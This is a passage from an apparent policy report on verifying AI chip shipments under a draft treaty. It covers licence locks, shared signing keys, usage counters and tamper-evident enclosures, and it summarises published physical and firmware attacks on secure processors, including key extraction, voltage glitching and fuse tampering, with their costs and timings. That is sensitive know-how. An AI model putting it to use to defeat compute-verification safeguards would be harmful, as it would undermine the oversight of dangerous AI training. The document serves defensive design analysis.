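The danger depends on who made the chips and who holds them. China would have reason to worry about NVIDIA chips held in the United States, and the United States about Huawei chips held in China. For NVIDIA chips held in China, the worry is instead that somebody with the signing keys could invent a start and accuse an honest holder.

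Another company's verification service may still rely on NVIDIA. When a customer asks Intel's service to check an NVIDIA chip on its own, the service forwards the evidence to NVIDIA and copies the answer into a statement that Intel signs. Checking the report locally removes this step, but the checking process that Gu and colleagues describe still gets its revocation answers and expected hashes from NVIDIA.

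The easiest protection to add is for both parties to register the chips' keys. Inspectors from each party would have every chip sign a nonce, and they would record its public key on a shared list. After that, they would accept only keys on the list, so they would reject a simulated chip that the manufacturer certified later.

The list doesn't help if the manufacturer kept copies of the private keys. Harack and colleagues note that remote attestation depends on the integrity of the embedded key, and that in one existing scheme the chip often receives its secret after manufacture. Whoever loads the secret could keep a copy. A future chip could generate a new key internally while inspectors from both sides watch, but if its random number generator were rigged, the generator's designer could still predict the key. Outsiders might also steal keys or use another chip's report, which are problems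 of physical security.

Firmware is a harder problem than certificates. A manufacturer could be compelled to sign a special version for use only during the journey, and the holder could restore the normal version before arrival, so the keys and firmware hashes would match at both ends. Requiring two signatures on all firmware, one from each side, would prevent this if the chip enforced the rule. A counting circuit that works regardless of the firmware would also prevent it. Both require the verifier to be confident about what is in the silicon.

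That confidence is hard to get from a finished chip. Harack and colleagues know of no way to image tens of billions of transistors, spread over dozens of layers, without destroying the chip. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so destroying a few samples doesn't show that the rest are unaltered. Random sampling does make a widespread alteration risky to attempt. If 5 percent of the chips were altered, a random sample of 60 would miss the alteration about 5 percent of the time, assuming the laboratory could recognise it. But sampling would never reveal that somebody had kept copies of the keys.

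Harack and colleagues suggest that the parties could instead check the design and manufacture together. They doubt this is politically feasible for the most advanced chips, because it could expose the trade secrets of firms such as NVIDIA and the chipmaker TSMC, and because the firms' governments would object too.

But a usage counter doesn't need an advanced chip. Laboratories can reliably image simpler chips with a single layer and much larger features, and counting and signing take relatively few transistors. The parties could put these functions in a small separate chip that both can inspect, sealed in with the accelerator. They could even use two such chips, one made by each side, and accept a reading only if both chips sign it, so that neither side could forge a reading alone. Separating the counter from the accelerator adds a weak point, because the holder may try to run the accelerator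 without the small chips recording it, and the seal has to prevent that.

Most of these protections would have to wait for new hardware. But every H100 already has an identity key, so the parties could register the public keys while they gather and list their chips during the draft treaty's first 120 days.

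## Withholding the licence a chip needs to run

A licence lock lets a verifier show that a chip didn't run in transit by showing that it couldn't have. If the lock works, a chip with no usable licence at departure can't compute unless someone issues one on the way. The verifier can do much of the checking before the truck leaves.

For each chip, the limit is a short sum:

largest possible computation = (allowance left in the chip + allowance in stored licences + allowance issued on the way) × operations per clock cycle

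The verifier has to bring this below the chip's share of B. A lock doesn't replace a counter, because a lock by itself keeps no record of use, and a holder who gets past it may be able to restore it before arrival.

### Petrie's licence file

Researchers at CNAS and at RAND, another US think tank, proposed such a lock for AI chips in January 2024 under the name offline licensing. Petrie then worked out the simplest version that a firmware update might add to existing chips. The licence is a small file that specifies one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. Petrie's example grants 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about 6.4 days on an H100 running at roughly 1.8 billion cycles per second.

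The chip handles licences as follows:

1. After secure boot, it looks in its local memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is a sensible amount, and that the regulator's signature is valid.
3. If no licence passes, it reports this and refuses to compute.
4. If one passes, it permanently records the number as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
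5. The meter falls as the clock runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

A chip without a licence could slow down instead of halting, an option that *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* calls throttling. A customs officer could then test a chip without asking anyone for permission. But halting is safer for a shipment, because 1,000 H100s slowed to 1 percent of their normal speed could still perform about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP in 14 days, slightly more than the draft treaty's monitoring level.

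Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six, and noted that details of the chips' internal design are not public.

The design's main practical limit is memory. The chip needs a permanent record of the licences it has used, or its owner could reuse them. Petrie would keep this record in the chip's few spare fuse bits. With 50 bits and one bit per licence, each licence would have to cover 36 days of running for the chip to last five years. Having so few bits makes a leftover licence more dangerous, because each one allows more computation. One unused licence on each of 1,000 H100s would allow about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the amount at which the draft treaty bans a training run.

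Unused allowance also disappears whenever the chip loses power, because keeping it would require rewritable memory that the owner can't alter from outside. This is inconvenient for a data centre, where a power cut on the first day of a 36-day licence wastes the other 35 days and uses up a fuse bit. It helps with a transfer, though, because unplugging the chip removes the first term of the sum.

### Clearing out stored licences before departure

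Stored licences are harder to deal with because an owner can stockpile them. Petrie proposes that regulators demand signed evidence from the chip that it has used its earlier licences before they issue more. The same evidence would be useful when the chip leaves the first site.

Suppose the issuer's ledger shows licences issued up to number 60 for each of 1,000 H100s, but the chips report 57 as the highest number they have used. Each chip then has three licences left. If each licence grants 10¹⁵ cycles, three are enough to run a chip for 19 days, or about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP across the shipment.

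The numbering rule lets the inspector cancel the unused licences without running the chips for 19 days to use them up. The inspector restarts each chip and gives it licence 61, which allows a single cycle. Once the chip has recorded 61 as used, it will reject 58, 59 and 60. At one bit per number, this uses four fuse bits. The chip then signs a report that its highest used number is 61, the inspector checks this against the ledger, and somebody unplugs the chip.

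On arrival, the highest used number should still be 61. If it is 62, somebody issued a licence during the journey and the chip used it. The record therefore also serves as a crude usage counter, although it would miss a run by a holder who had bypassed the licence check.

The procedure works only if the ledger lists every licence made. If an official with access to the signing key secretly makes licence 62 and gives it to the holder, the departure check will find nothing wrong. The chips would also need to include the highest licence number they have used in their signed reports.

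### Licences that answer a fresh nonce

Petrie also describes a variant for chips that have no secure memory to spare. At start-up, the chip generates a request containing a random nonce. The owner sends the request to the regulator, which signs and returns it. The chip can then perform a set number of operations before it needs a new signed request. Nobody can prepare a signed request in advance, because the nonce doesn't exist until the chip generates it. Petrie notes that this makes the system more complex but prevents the reuse of licences.

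| | Licence stored in advance | Licence answering a fresh nonce |
|---|---|---|
| Can the holder save it for the journey? | Yes, unless the inspector cancels it | No, if power-off erases the nonce and the allowance |
| What must the verifier check at departure? | The signed licence record, against the issuer's ledger | That the chip has lost power |
| How much permanent memory does it need? | One mark per licence | None for the licences |
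| When must the owner contact the issuer? | Before the stored licences run out | At every start, and whenever the allowance runs out |

The second kind suits transfers much better. The departure check only requires watching somebody unplug the chips, and the issuer then declines to answer until the chips reach the receiving site. The issuer can still allow a test on the way. A 20-minute customs test of an H100 takes about 2.2 × 10¹² cycles. Testing all 1,000 chips would add at most about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP at the planning rate, and the issuer would have a record of every answer it gave.

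Withholding the licence also helps with emergency transfers, when there may be no inspector at departure. If each answer lets a chip run for one day and the issuer stops answering as soon as it receives notice, 1,000 H100s could then perform at most about 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, even if the holder never unplugs them. That is above the monitoring level but below the post-training limit. Answers that last half a day would halve this maximum.

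A nonce does not show where a chip is, so the holder could start the chips in a warehouse, send in their requests and say that the chips had arrived. An inspector at the receiving site therefore has to collect the requests from the chips there and sign them before the issuer replies.

### Thousands of small locks

In Petrie's firmware design, the lock depends on a single check. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, a later paper by Petrie, proposes replacing that check with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread through the chip. Each block generates its own nonce, checks the signed answer and keeps its own allowance. The allowance starts at zero when the power comes on and falls by one with each operation the block permits. When the allowance is zero, the block stops doing some small job that the rest of the chip needs, such as adding numbers or directing data left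 or right.

The paper calls withholding the licence a deadman's switch, after devices that stop a machine when the operator lets go. A chip in a shielded basement might never receive an "off" signal, but it can't run for long without new licences.

Someone trying to unlock the chip would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the work they do. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would take about 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. The public key is part of the circuit, so a firmware update cannot replace it.

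A holder could reuse an old answer if a nonce repeated, but a repeat is very unlikely. The paper considers a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two requests per block per day for five years. That comes to about 3.7 trillion answers, and the chance that a new 128-bit nonce would match an earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁶. The paper's figure is ten times higher because of an arithmetic error, which makes no practical difference.

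Random number generators are hard to inspect, and a future quantum computer might break the signatures, so the paper suggests mixing several kinds of block on the same chip. One kind numbers its requests with antifuses, and about 2,000 would cover daily licences for five years. Another uses no cryptography but holds 10,000 secret bits that the issuer also knows, and each answer must contain 50 that the block picks at random. After 100 answers, an eavesdropper might know half of the secret and could guess the rest of an answer in about 2²⁵ tries, which would take about a year at one try per second. In 90 days of storage, a holder could get through 23 percent of the possibilities for each such block, which is a reason to use these blocks only alongside others.

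To avoid storing secrets that somebody could extract, the blocks in the main design send only random numbers, which don't show which chip produced them. This matters for transfers because a holder with a licensed data centre could pass on requests from chips in a warehouse as if they came from the data centre. If the issuer limits the number of answers per site, the holder has to leave one data-centre chip idle for each warehouse chip it runs. Its total computation then doesn't grow, but some of it takes place where no inspector can see it. The chip could prevent this by signing each batch of random numbers with its identity key, but it would then have to store a secret that somebody could extract.

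If a warehouse or new site has no network connection, an inspector can carry the requests out and the answers back on a storage device. The requests are small enough for this. The paper puts a chip's nonces at about 10 kB, so those of 1,000 chips would take up about 10 MB.

The paper presents a design and analyses possible attacks, but reports no measurements from a working chip. According to the paper, hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and new chips then need more time to displace old ones. CNAS estimated that adequate hardware security would take leading firms between 18 months and four years of work. A lock on existing chips would have to be implemented in firmware.

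### Two signatures out of three

Whoever signs the licences decides which chips run. Petrie would let chip manufacturers deliver the licences but not sign them, because they might be reluctant to refuse their own customers. Petrie also suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two thirds, to reduce the damage from a leaked key.

Suppose the United States, China and the treaty's technical body each hold one key, and a licence needs any two signatures. One stolen key is not enough to issue a licence. If China refuses to sign for a shipment that has arrived properly, the United States and the technical body can still license it. But two parties can conspire to license a secret run, or to keep the third party's chips switched off.

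The table compares this rule with the alternatives. Its figures are based on illustrative assumptions: each key has a 5 percent chance of being stolen in a year, each party has a 5 percent chance of refusing to sign a licence it should sign, and all these events are independent.

| Signatures needed | Chance that thieves can issue licences | Chance that refusals block a proper licence |
|---|---|---|
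| One of three | 14% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Three of three | 0.01% | 14% |

In practice, refusals would not be independent, since a political crisis could affect all three parties at once. Key thefts might not be independent either, if all three parties store their keys in the same supplier's equipment.

Shared signing protects much less in the firmware design, because the regulators' public keys are part of the firmware. Unless the firmware also needs two signatures, the manufacturer alone can replace those keys or remove the licence check. Keys built into the circuit avoid this problem, but the parties then have to check the circuit.

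### NVIDIA's mining limiter

NVIDIA has some experience with locks that customers want to remove. In February 2021 it announced that its GeForce RTX 3060 gaming card would detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and run at about half speed, so that miners would leave more cards for gamers. According to NVIDIA, a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would stop anyone from removing the limit.

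Within three weeks of the card going on sale, NVIDIA published a driver for developers that accidentally contained internal code removing the limit in some configurations. The company withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it, and owners needed only an ordinary computer and a free download to use it. NVIDIA put similar limits on later cards, and in May 2022 NiceHash, a marketplace for mining, released software that restored their full mining speed.

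Petrie thinks a licence check would probably be simpler to build than the mining limiter, because it doesn't have to recognise what the chip is computing. It would also give attackers less feedback. The owner of a card that mines at half speed can try one change after another and measure the result, but an attacker with a halted chip learns little about how close an attempt came.

Neither advantage would help against a mistake by the manufacturer, such as a signed firmware release that leaves out the licence check. Petrie recommends thorough testing of each release, outside review and rewards for people who report flaws. The issuer could also refuse to license transfers for a few weeks after a new release, which would give outsiders time to find an error before it affects a shipment.

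### The dispute over kill switches

NVIDIA says its chips have no kill switches, back doors or tracking hardware. In August 2025 it argued that building such controls into chips would help hackers and hostile governments and damage trust in American technology. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market, and NVIDIA denied that the chip had any.

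CNAS responds to the general worry by arguing that operating licences need neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors. The owner knows about the lock, and the chip opens no hidden channel for outside commands. This answers the concern about security well, but it addresses dependence less fully. The owner's chips still stop if a foreign official doesn't sign a file, and the owner will care little whether the mechanism counts as a kill switch or an expired licence.

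Chinese suspicion is also understandable given the purpose of the early proposals. CNAS presents on-chip mechanisms mainly as a way to enforce US export controls without weakening American technology firms, and only later as a basis for international agreements. China would have little reason to accept a licensing system that Washington alone controls. It might accept one that requires two of three signatures, covers American chips on the same terms and uses circuits that Chinese engineers have inspected.

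In these designs, a thief who steals the master key can issue licences that let chips run when they shouldn't, but can't use the key to turn chips off. To turn chips off, an attacker would have to destroy every copy of the keys or cut the owners off from the issuer. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends keeping encrypted backups in several countries in case keys are destroyed, and issuing licences that last for days in case owners are cut off. It also recommends different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft doesn't unlock them all. In the firmware design, a stolen firmware key is worse, because the thief could sign firmware that does anything, including disabling the chip.

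The remaining risk is that the legitimate issuers deliberately refuse to grant licences. If every chip needs a new licence each day, a dispute over trade or Taiwan could lead them to stop data centres that hospitals and banks rely on. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that such concentrated control could hinder legitimate business and infringe on personal freedoms.

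The parties could limit this danger by applying the lock only during transfers. Chips in declared facilities would run without licences, and inspectors would switch the lock on and off with signed commands, as in the transit mode for counters. A dispute could then strand a shipment but couldn't shut down a working data centre. However, the lock wouldn't stop chips from running if they left without the command, whether thieves took them or the holder moved them in a real or pretended emergency.

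Faults are a more ordinary risk. The 2025 design works because the chip's computations go wrong if even a few blocks don't function, but broken blocks have the same effect. If each of 10,000 blocks had a one-in-a-million chance of failing, about 1 percent of chips would have at least one bad block. The paper predicts that manufacturers will manage this as they do for the many other circuits in a chip. If inspectors find that a chip won't start on arrival, it may simply be faulty.

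### Chip security in US law

As of December 4, 2026, Congress had not enacted any of the pending chip security bills, but it was close to doing so. The most relevant is the Chip Security Act, which began with an idea from Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips. In 2025, he told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips after their sale and to prevent them from starting up without a proper licence under the export controls.

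The second part has been dropped. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page by a group that supports the bill, says the bill explicitly forbids back doors, kill switches and spyware. But the clause it quotes says only that the bill "may not be construed as requiring" them. Under that wording, a manufacturer could still add a lock voluntarily or under a treaty.

The remaining material concerns location. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent to a foreign country or moved within one. The mechanism could be hardware, firmware, software or a physical measure, and periodic inspections would be enough. Rehman objects that a year is too long and that owners can prepare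 for inspections unless the inspections are random or at very short notice.

The industry has given conflicting answers on whether tracking is possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that they could of course track the chips. The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment.

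Congressional leaders have agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on December 3 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed. That week NVIDIA announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its previously optional monitoring service.

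These measures would mostly help a verifier at the two ends of a journey. A system that locates chips by sending them signals gets no reply from a chip in a crate, or from one running offline in a warehouse. The committee's text covers only chips that go abroad or move within a foreign country, so chips travelling between two sites in the United States would need no mechanism.

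## How physical attacks could falsify the evidence

Usage counters, signed readings and licences all depend on secrets and circuits inside the chip, and during a transfer the holder has the chip and employs the guards who would keep attackers away from it. The holder can open a server, attach equipment to the board or send a few chips to a laboratory. Makers of secure processors don't promise that their products will withstand such attacks. According to The Hacker News, both Intel and AMD treat physical attacks on a server's memory connections as out of scope. NVIDIA's protection for the H100, as Gu and colleagues describe it, is designed to resist an attacker who taps the link between the host and the chip, but not one who opens the package and probes the wiring between the processor and its memory.

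A successful attack could let the holder steal a signing key, skip a security check, change a bit in memory, keep a meter from recording work, or make the chip unreadable.

### Stolen signing keys

A holder who has a chip's private key can sign any count on an ordinary computer, and the signature will be genuine. The cheapest demonstration on current hardware is *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, disclosed in October 2025), which describes a device that sits between a server's memory module and its slot and records the encrypted data passing through. The second-hand equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price of such a set-up at about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system (Schneier, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025), but a holder already has that control. The attack takes three minutes according to Schneier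 and about 15 according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

The attack works because these server processors encrypt memory deterministically. The same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted, so an observer can recognise repeated values and infer a secret from them.

Chuang and colleagues extracted the Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the keys that sign a processor's attestations, from an Intel server processor with fully up-to-date security. They could then sign any statement about what an Intel machine was running. On AMD's Zen 5 server processors, they extracted signing keys from an encryption program inside a protected virtual machine, but these were the program's keys, not AMD's attestation keys.

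Researchers passed NVIDIA's check while running work without any protection, by presenting the genuine attestation of a GPU in another computer as their own. They did not extract a key from an NVIDIA chip. An inspector who has registered each chip's key would notice that the report came from the wrong GPU. The holder could still put a substitute in the crate and forward the inspector's nonce to the registered chip somewhere else. The inspector can prevent this by using their own host, without a network connection, to read the chips.

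TEE.fail would do more damage if the evidence came from the server processor, for example from a counting program in its protected memory. At 15 minutes per server, one person could in about 31 hours take keys from the 125 servers that hold 1,000 H100s. The device used in the attack cannot be attached to an H100's memory, which is inside the package with the processor.

Two attacks disclosed shortly before TEE.fail work on older DDR4 memory. WireTap extracted an Intel signing key in under 45 minutes, also with less than $1,000 of equipment. Battering RAM makes several memory addresses point to the same physical location and uses the overlap to extract secrets. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to deterministic encryption. Fixing this would require a redesigned memory-encryption circuit, and the paper considers it unrealistic to wait for one. Intel has indicated that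 it can't repair existing processors with an update. When The Hacker News reported on TEE.fail, there was no evidence that anyone had used it outside research.

### Unique keys and revocation

How much a holder can forge with one stolen key depends on how many chips share it and on which keys the verifier accepts:

| Type of key | What the verifier accepts | What one stolen key can forge |
|---|---|---|
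| Shared by every chip of a model | Any report signed with that key | Readings for the whole shipment |
| Unique to each chip | Any key that the manufacturer has certified | Readings for any number of imaginary chips |
| Unique to each chip | Only the key registered for that chip | Readings for one chip |

The Intel key in TEE.fail falls in the middle row. It came from one machine, but services that accepted any certified Intel processor could not tell that a statement signed with it came from somewhere else. Unique keys therefore protect a shipment only if the verifier also keeps a register of them.

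*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. Shen and Qin first ran their own code on the processor's security core. This step relied on a decryption key that is the same in every Milan processor, so anyone who gets it from one can use it against all the others. They then recovered the root seed, a secret unique to each processor from which it derives its attestation keys. They needed full control of the server's software and the ability to replace its firmware, but no physical equipment.

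The result also shows that a firmware update doesn't always make stolen secrets useless. AMD derives a new attestation key after each security update, so that a key stolen through a flaw in old firmware can't sign for the new version. But a holder with the root seed can compute the key for any version, including versions that AMD hasn't released, so the verifier has to reject that processor's identity altogether.

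Revoking a key also requires somebody to notice the theft, and a holder who wants to keep forging readings won't report it. Replacing keys on a schedule avoids this problem. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes an Intel scheme, not yet in use, in which a data centre's operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. A factory reset gives the processor a new identity, which invalidates statements about the old one. If AI chips could replace their keys in a similar way, an inspector could watch the replacement just before departure. Any key stolen earlier would then be useless, and the holder would have to attack every chip again on each journey. The H100's identity key is permanent, so this would need a new design.

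Chuang and colleagues report that some services are starting to use lists of processors known to be in physically secure places. A transfer register can't rely on location in the same way, because a chip leaves its secure place when it is loaded for transport.

### Skipped checks

A very short drop in supply voltage can make a processor skip an instruction or calculate a wrong result. If the drop comes while the chip is checking its firmware at start-up, the chip may accept firmware it should reject. This form of fault injection has worked on processors from NVIDIA and AMD.

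Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021), in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, attacked NVIDIA's Tegra X2, a 2016 chip for cars and other embedded devices. They had physical access to a development board and used cheap, widely available equipment. An automatic search found the right timing for the glitch in about eight hours. They could then switch on a hidden factory loader in less than ten seconds, run their own code and read out secret keys. NVIDIA reproduced the result and told them that newer Tegra chips have countermeasures.

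*One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021) describes a similar attack on the security processor in three generations of AMD's EPYC server chips. The parts cost about $42. Each processor needed around half an hour of manual preparation and less than six hours of automatic searching. After that, the attack succeeded in 13.5 to 46.5 minutes on average, depending on the generation, and could run unattended. It also gave the attackers the processor's endorsement keys, so making the processor skip a check once could let them forge signatures for years.

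Neither target is a data-centre AI chip, and the experiments are five years old. They are still relevant to a counter in firmware, because one successful fault could let the holder load firmware that doesn't update the counter, without an old version or the manufacturer's help.

A circuit that records every start before the firmware check would make this attack easy to notice. Buhren and Krachenfels made about 1,100 attempts an hour, each with a restart. At that rate, a 46.5-minute attack would leave about 850 new marks, or use up all the chip's spare fuses and stop it from starting. A faulty chip could also restart repeatedly and waste fuses without any attack, so the designer might allow only a few starts per hour. This limit would also slow the attack, since 850 attempts at ten starts an hour would take three and a half days.

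Chips can also carry fault detectors. NVIDIA has patented a circuit in which parts of a chip with separate power supplies monitor each other's voltage. Designers can also repeat important checks, so that one fault isn't enough to bypass them. Bittner and colleagues recommend using both, since any one detector may miss some faults. NVIDIA also suggested protecting the sensitive power lines on the board with tough epoxy and metal shielding. A holder could avoid the epoxy and shielding by moving the chip to a custom board, which is feasible for one chip but a lot of work for a thousand.

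Ansari doubts that the small security blocks in Petrie's licensing design have enough room for fault detectors and for protection against attackers who infer a key from power use.

### Altered memory bits

Attacks on one-time-programmable memory could read its bits, set them or clear them, and a usage counter is not equally vulnerable to all three.

An attacker who reads a chip's one-time-programmable memory may learn a secret key stored there, but reading a usage mark doesn't remove it. In January 2025, Raspberry Pi announced the results of a public contest to extract a secret from this kind of memory in its RP2350, a microcontroller that costs about a dollar. One winning entry used a voltage fault to get past the lock on the memory. In another, the security firm IOActive opened the chip and read the antifuses with a focused ion beam, an instrument that laboratories use to study faulty chips.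 IOActive's basic method gave a combined value for neighbouring pairs of bits, so separating them would take more work. The contest showed that antifuses can't be relied on to keep a secret from a well-equipped laboratory.

Setting extra bits can't directly hide use either, because it only raises the count, but it can defeat the system indirectly. Shen and Qin found that Milan's secret fuses were protected against reading but not against writing. One of their methods used this to install their own approval key, so the processor would accept firmware they had signed. The other set the bits of the secret seed one at a time and restarted the processor after each to see whether its attestation key changed. If the key changed, the bit had been zero. The seed has 256 bits, so at five minutes per restart this would take about 21 hours.

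Both methods change the fuses permanently, so an inspector with an independent way to examine them could detect the tampering. The chip's own signed report isn't enough, because by then the holder can forge it. The better defence is to block all writing to the key fuses after manufacture. AMD had also designed error checks that would have limited the bit-by-bit method, but they were switched off.

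The most direct way to falsify a count would be to clear a mark, which none of these experiments did. A state laboratory that edits circuits with an ion beam might make a set bit read as unset, but it would have to open each package and leave it looking and working as before. The designer can make this harder by storing each mark in several places spread across the chip, as AMD already does with its most important flags.

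Ordinary working memory is easier to change. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes flipping bits in an NVIDIA GPU's memory with Rowhammer, a technique that disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing their neighbours. The flips let an attacker take control of memory on the GPU and then on the host, steal cryptographic keys and tamper with AI models. The paper demonstrates the complete attack on one GPU and simulates the bit flips on others. An NVIDIA chip's identity key is in fuses that only its security processor can read, so Rowhammer wouldn't expose it directly. The attack is still another reason to write each usage mark to permanent storage before the work starts.

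### Meters that miss work

Little direct evidence exists about attacks on usage meters in AI chips, because on-chip metering is still at the research stage. Ansari considers the performance counters on current chips the weakest candidates for such meters, since they were built for debugging and firmware can access them. Ansari also sees licence checks and allowance counters as targets for voltage faults.

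If the metering chip is separate from the accelerator, the holder might cut the connection between them or imitate the signal of an idle accelerator. To prevent this, the accelerator could stop whenever it doesn't receive regular signed messages from the meter.

Extra meters help most if defeating one doesn't make it easier to defeat the others. Suppose a holder has a 20 percent chance of defeating any one meter without leaving a trace. If three independent meters measure clock cycles, powered-on time and energy, the chance of defeating all three is 0.8 percent. If all three pass their totals through the same firmware, one flaw there defeats them together, and the chance rises to at least 20 percent. The designer should therefore give each meter its own storage and, if possible, its own signing key.

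### Chips made unreadable

The holder can also destroy the evidence by damaging the chip, erasing its keys or filling the counter's memory until no new mark fits. Cloud security gives little help here because, as Gu and colleagues note, its threat model leaves out attacks on availability, since the operator of a data centre can always switch a customer's machine off. A cloud customer's secrets stay safe when a chip stops working, but a verifier still has to consider that the chip may have done two weeks of forbidden work first.

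The verifier can still calculate an upper limit on that work. At the planning rate, an unreadable H100 could have performed at most about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in 14 days, so nine such chips could exceed 10²² FLOP, the draft treaty's monitoring level. After 90 days in storage, two would be enough. The parties could count each unreadable chip's maximum against the shipment's allowance, so that the holder gains nothing by destroying a record.

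This rule also penalizes attacks that sometimes ruin chips. If an attack ruins 1 percent of chips, a holder who uses it on 1,000 will deliver about ten unreadable ones, but a holder who uses it on only 16 has an 85 percent chance of ruining none.

### The cost of attacking 1,000 chips

Suppose that an attack takes six hours per chip, roughly the upper end of the search time for AMD's processors, and that an AI chip would take about as long. That is a guess, since nobody has published such an attack on an H100. A thousand chips then need 6,000 hours of bench time. The table assumes that the benches work day and night and that the holder starts computing only after treating every chip:

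| Benches | Time to treat 1,000 H100s | Computation left in 14 days | Computation left in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 days | None | 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 20 | 12.5 days | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 50 | 5 days | 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The work takes up much of a two-week transfer, even without counting the time the holder needs to set up the servers. It hardly matters in 90 days of storage, because a holder with only ten benches would still have time for more than five times the computation at which the draft treaty bans a training run.

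Money is a weaker obstacle. If all 6,000 hours were skilled work at $100 an hour, the attack would cost $600,000. If machines did the searching and each chip needed only half an hour of skilled work, the labour would cost $50,000, and 50 sets of parts at the AMD experiment's prices would add about $2,000. With 50 benches, the holder would gain 216,000 chip-hours in a 14-day transfer, worth $432,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. In 90 days it would gain about two million chip-hours, worth $4.1 million. These chip-hours might be worth far more to a holder whom the treaty bars from doing the work openly.

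The holder doesn't have to attack the whole shipment. One bench could attack 16 H100s in four days, and in the remaining ten days of a two-week transfer those chips could perform about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP. With 90 days and two benches, about 170 of the 1,000 chips would be enough to pass 10²⁴ FLOP, while the other 830 stayed in their crates with accurate records.

Ansari's argument that invasive attacks don't scale is convincing for ion-beam attacks. At a week per chip, ten laboratories would need almost two years to attack 1,000 chips. The argument is much less convincing for voltage faults, which a cheap machine can repeat automatically, and it doesn't apply to software-only attacks. Shen and Qin's method could run on every vulnerable server in a warehouse at once, so attacking 1,000 servers would take hardly longer than attacking one. AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors have an additional check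 that stops the first stage of that attack, but a similar flaw in an AI chip would undermine the evidence from a whole shipment.

A holder that spends six hours extracting a chip's key on the first journey can forge that chip's readings on every later journey until somebody replaces the key.

### Detecting an attack on an unpowered chip

A running chip can check for an attack by measuring its supply voltage and testing whether the fine wires around it are intact, and it can erase its keys if something is wrong. In a crate it has no power, so none of this works. The holder can open the package, disable the sensors and close it again, and the chip will have no record of this when it next starts. Voltage faults are somewhat easier to catch because they require the chip to be running, which means its detectors have power too. This doesn't help if the holder has already disabled the detectors.

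One answer is a battery-powered monitor connected to a mesh of fine wires around the chip and its meter. The monitor erases the signing key if anyone cuts the mesh. The design by Petrie and colleagues would wipe secrets in this way and could also blow fuses, which would leave a permanent mark. The main difficulty is false alarms, as with battery-backed counters, and here cold or vibration could cause them as well as a flat battery. Supplying enough energy is easier. A monitor drawing 10 microwatts, an illustrative figure, would use about 80 joules in 90 days, and an ordinary coin cell holds about 2,400. Blowing a fuse takes a short pulse at a higher voltage, so the enclosure would also need to store enough charge for that.

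The other defense needs no power during the journey. The manufacturer surrounds the chip with a cover whose electrical properties vary slightly from one cover to the next. Each time the chip starts, it measures the cover and uses the result to unlock its signing key. If somebody has drilled through or replaced the cover, the measurements differ and the chip can't unlock the key to sign. Opening the cover during the journey also gains the holder less, because the stored key is encrypted and decrypting it requires an undamaged cover.

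The chip has to tolerate some change in the cover's measurements, since temperature and rough handling also affect them. Suppose measuring the cover gives 256 bits, a normal journey changes eight of them, and a small hole changes another ten. If the chip accepts up to 20 changed bits, it misses the hole. If it accepts only 12, it detects the hole but also rejects some chips that nobody tampered with after a rough winter journey. The parties would have to measure both error rates on real shipments. The cover also doesn't protect against attacks through the power and data connections, which have to pass through it.

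Both kinds of enclosure are difficult to build around an AI chip because they must let out the chip's heat, and an H100 can draw 700 watts. Enclosing only a small metering chip is easier but leaves its connection to the accelerator exposed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists protection against tampering, possibly by states, among the problems that still need research.

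Chips that already exist have neither kind of protection, but the parties could put the enclosure around the crate instead. Unpowered chips give off no heat, so the crate needs no cooling and can have a continuous wire mesh with a battery-powered monitor. The verifier can supply and test the monitor. The holder would have to get through the mesh to run or alter any chip. If the monitor failed in transit, the inspector would have one crate to investigate and could use the chips' own counters as a second source of evidence.

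## Looking for wear in the silicon

Running a chip slows its transistors slightly, and forging its usage count does not reverse this. If an inspector can measure the slowing, the evidence no longer depends on a number stored in the chip. The measurement's usefulness depends mainly on how much the chip had already been used. Two weeks of secret running should leave a clear trace on an unused chip but hardly any on one that has spent two years in a data centre.

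### Why transistors slow down

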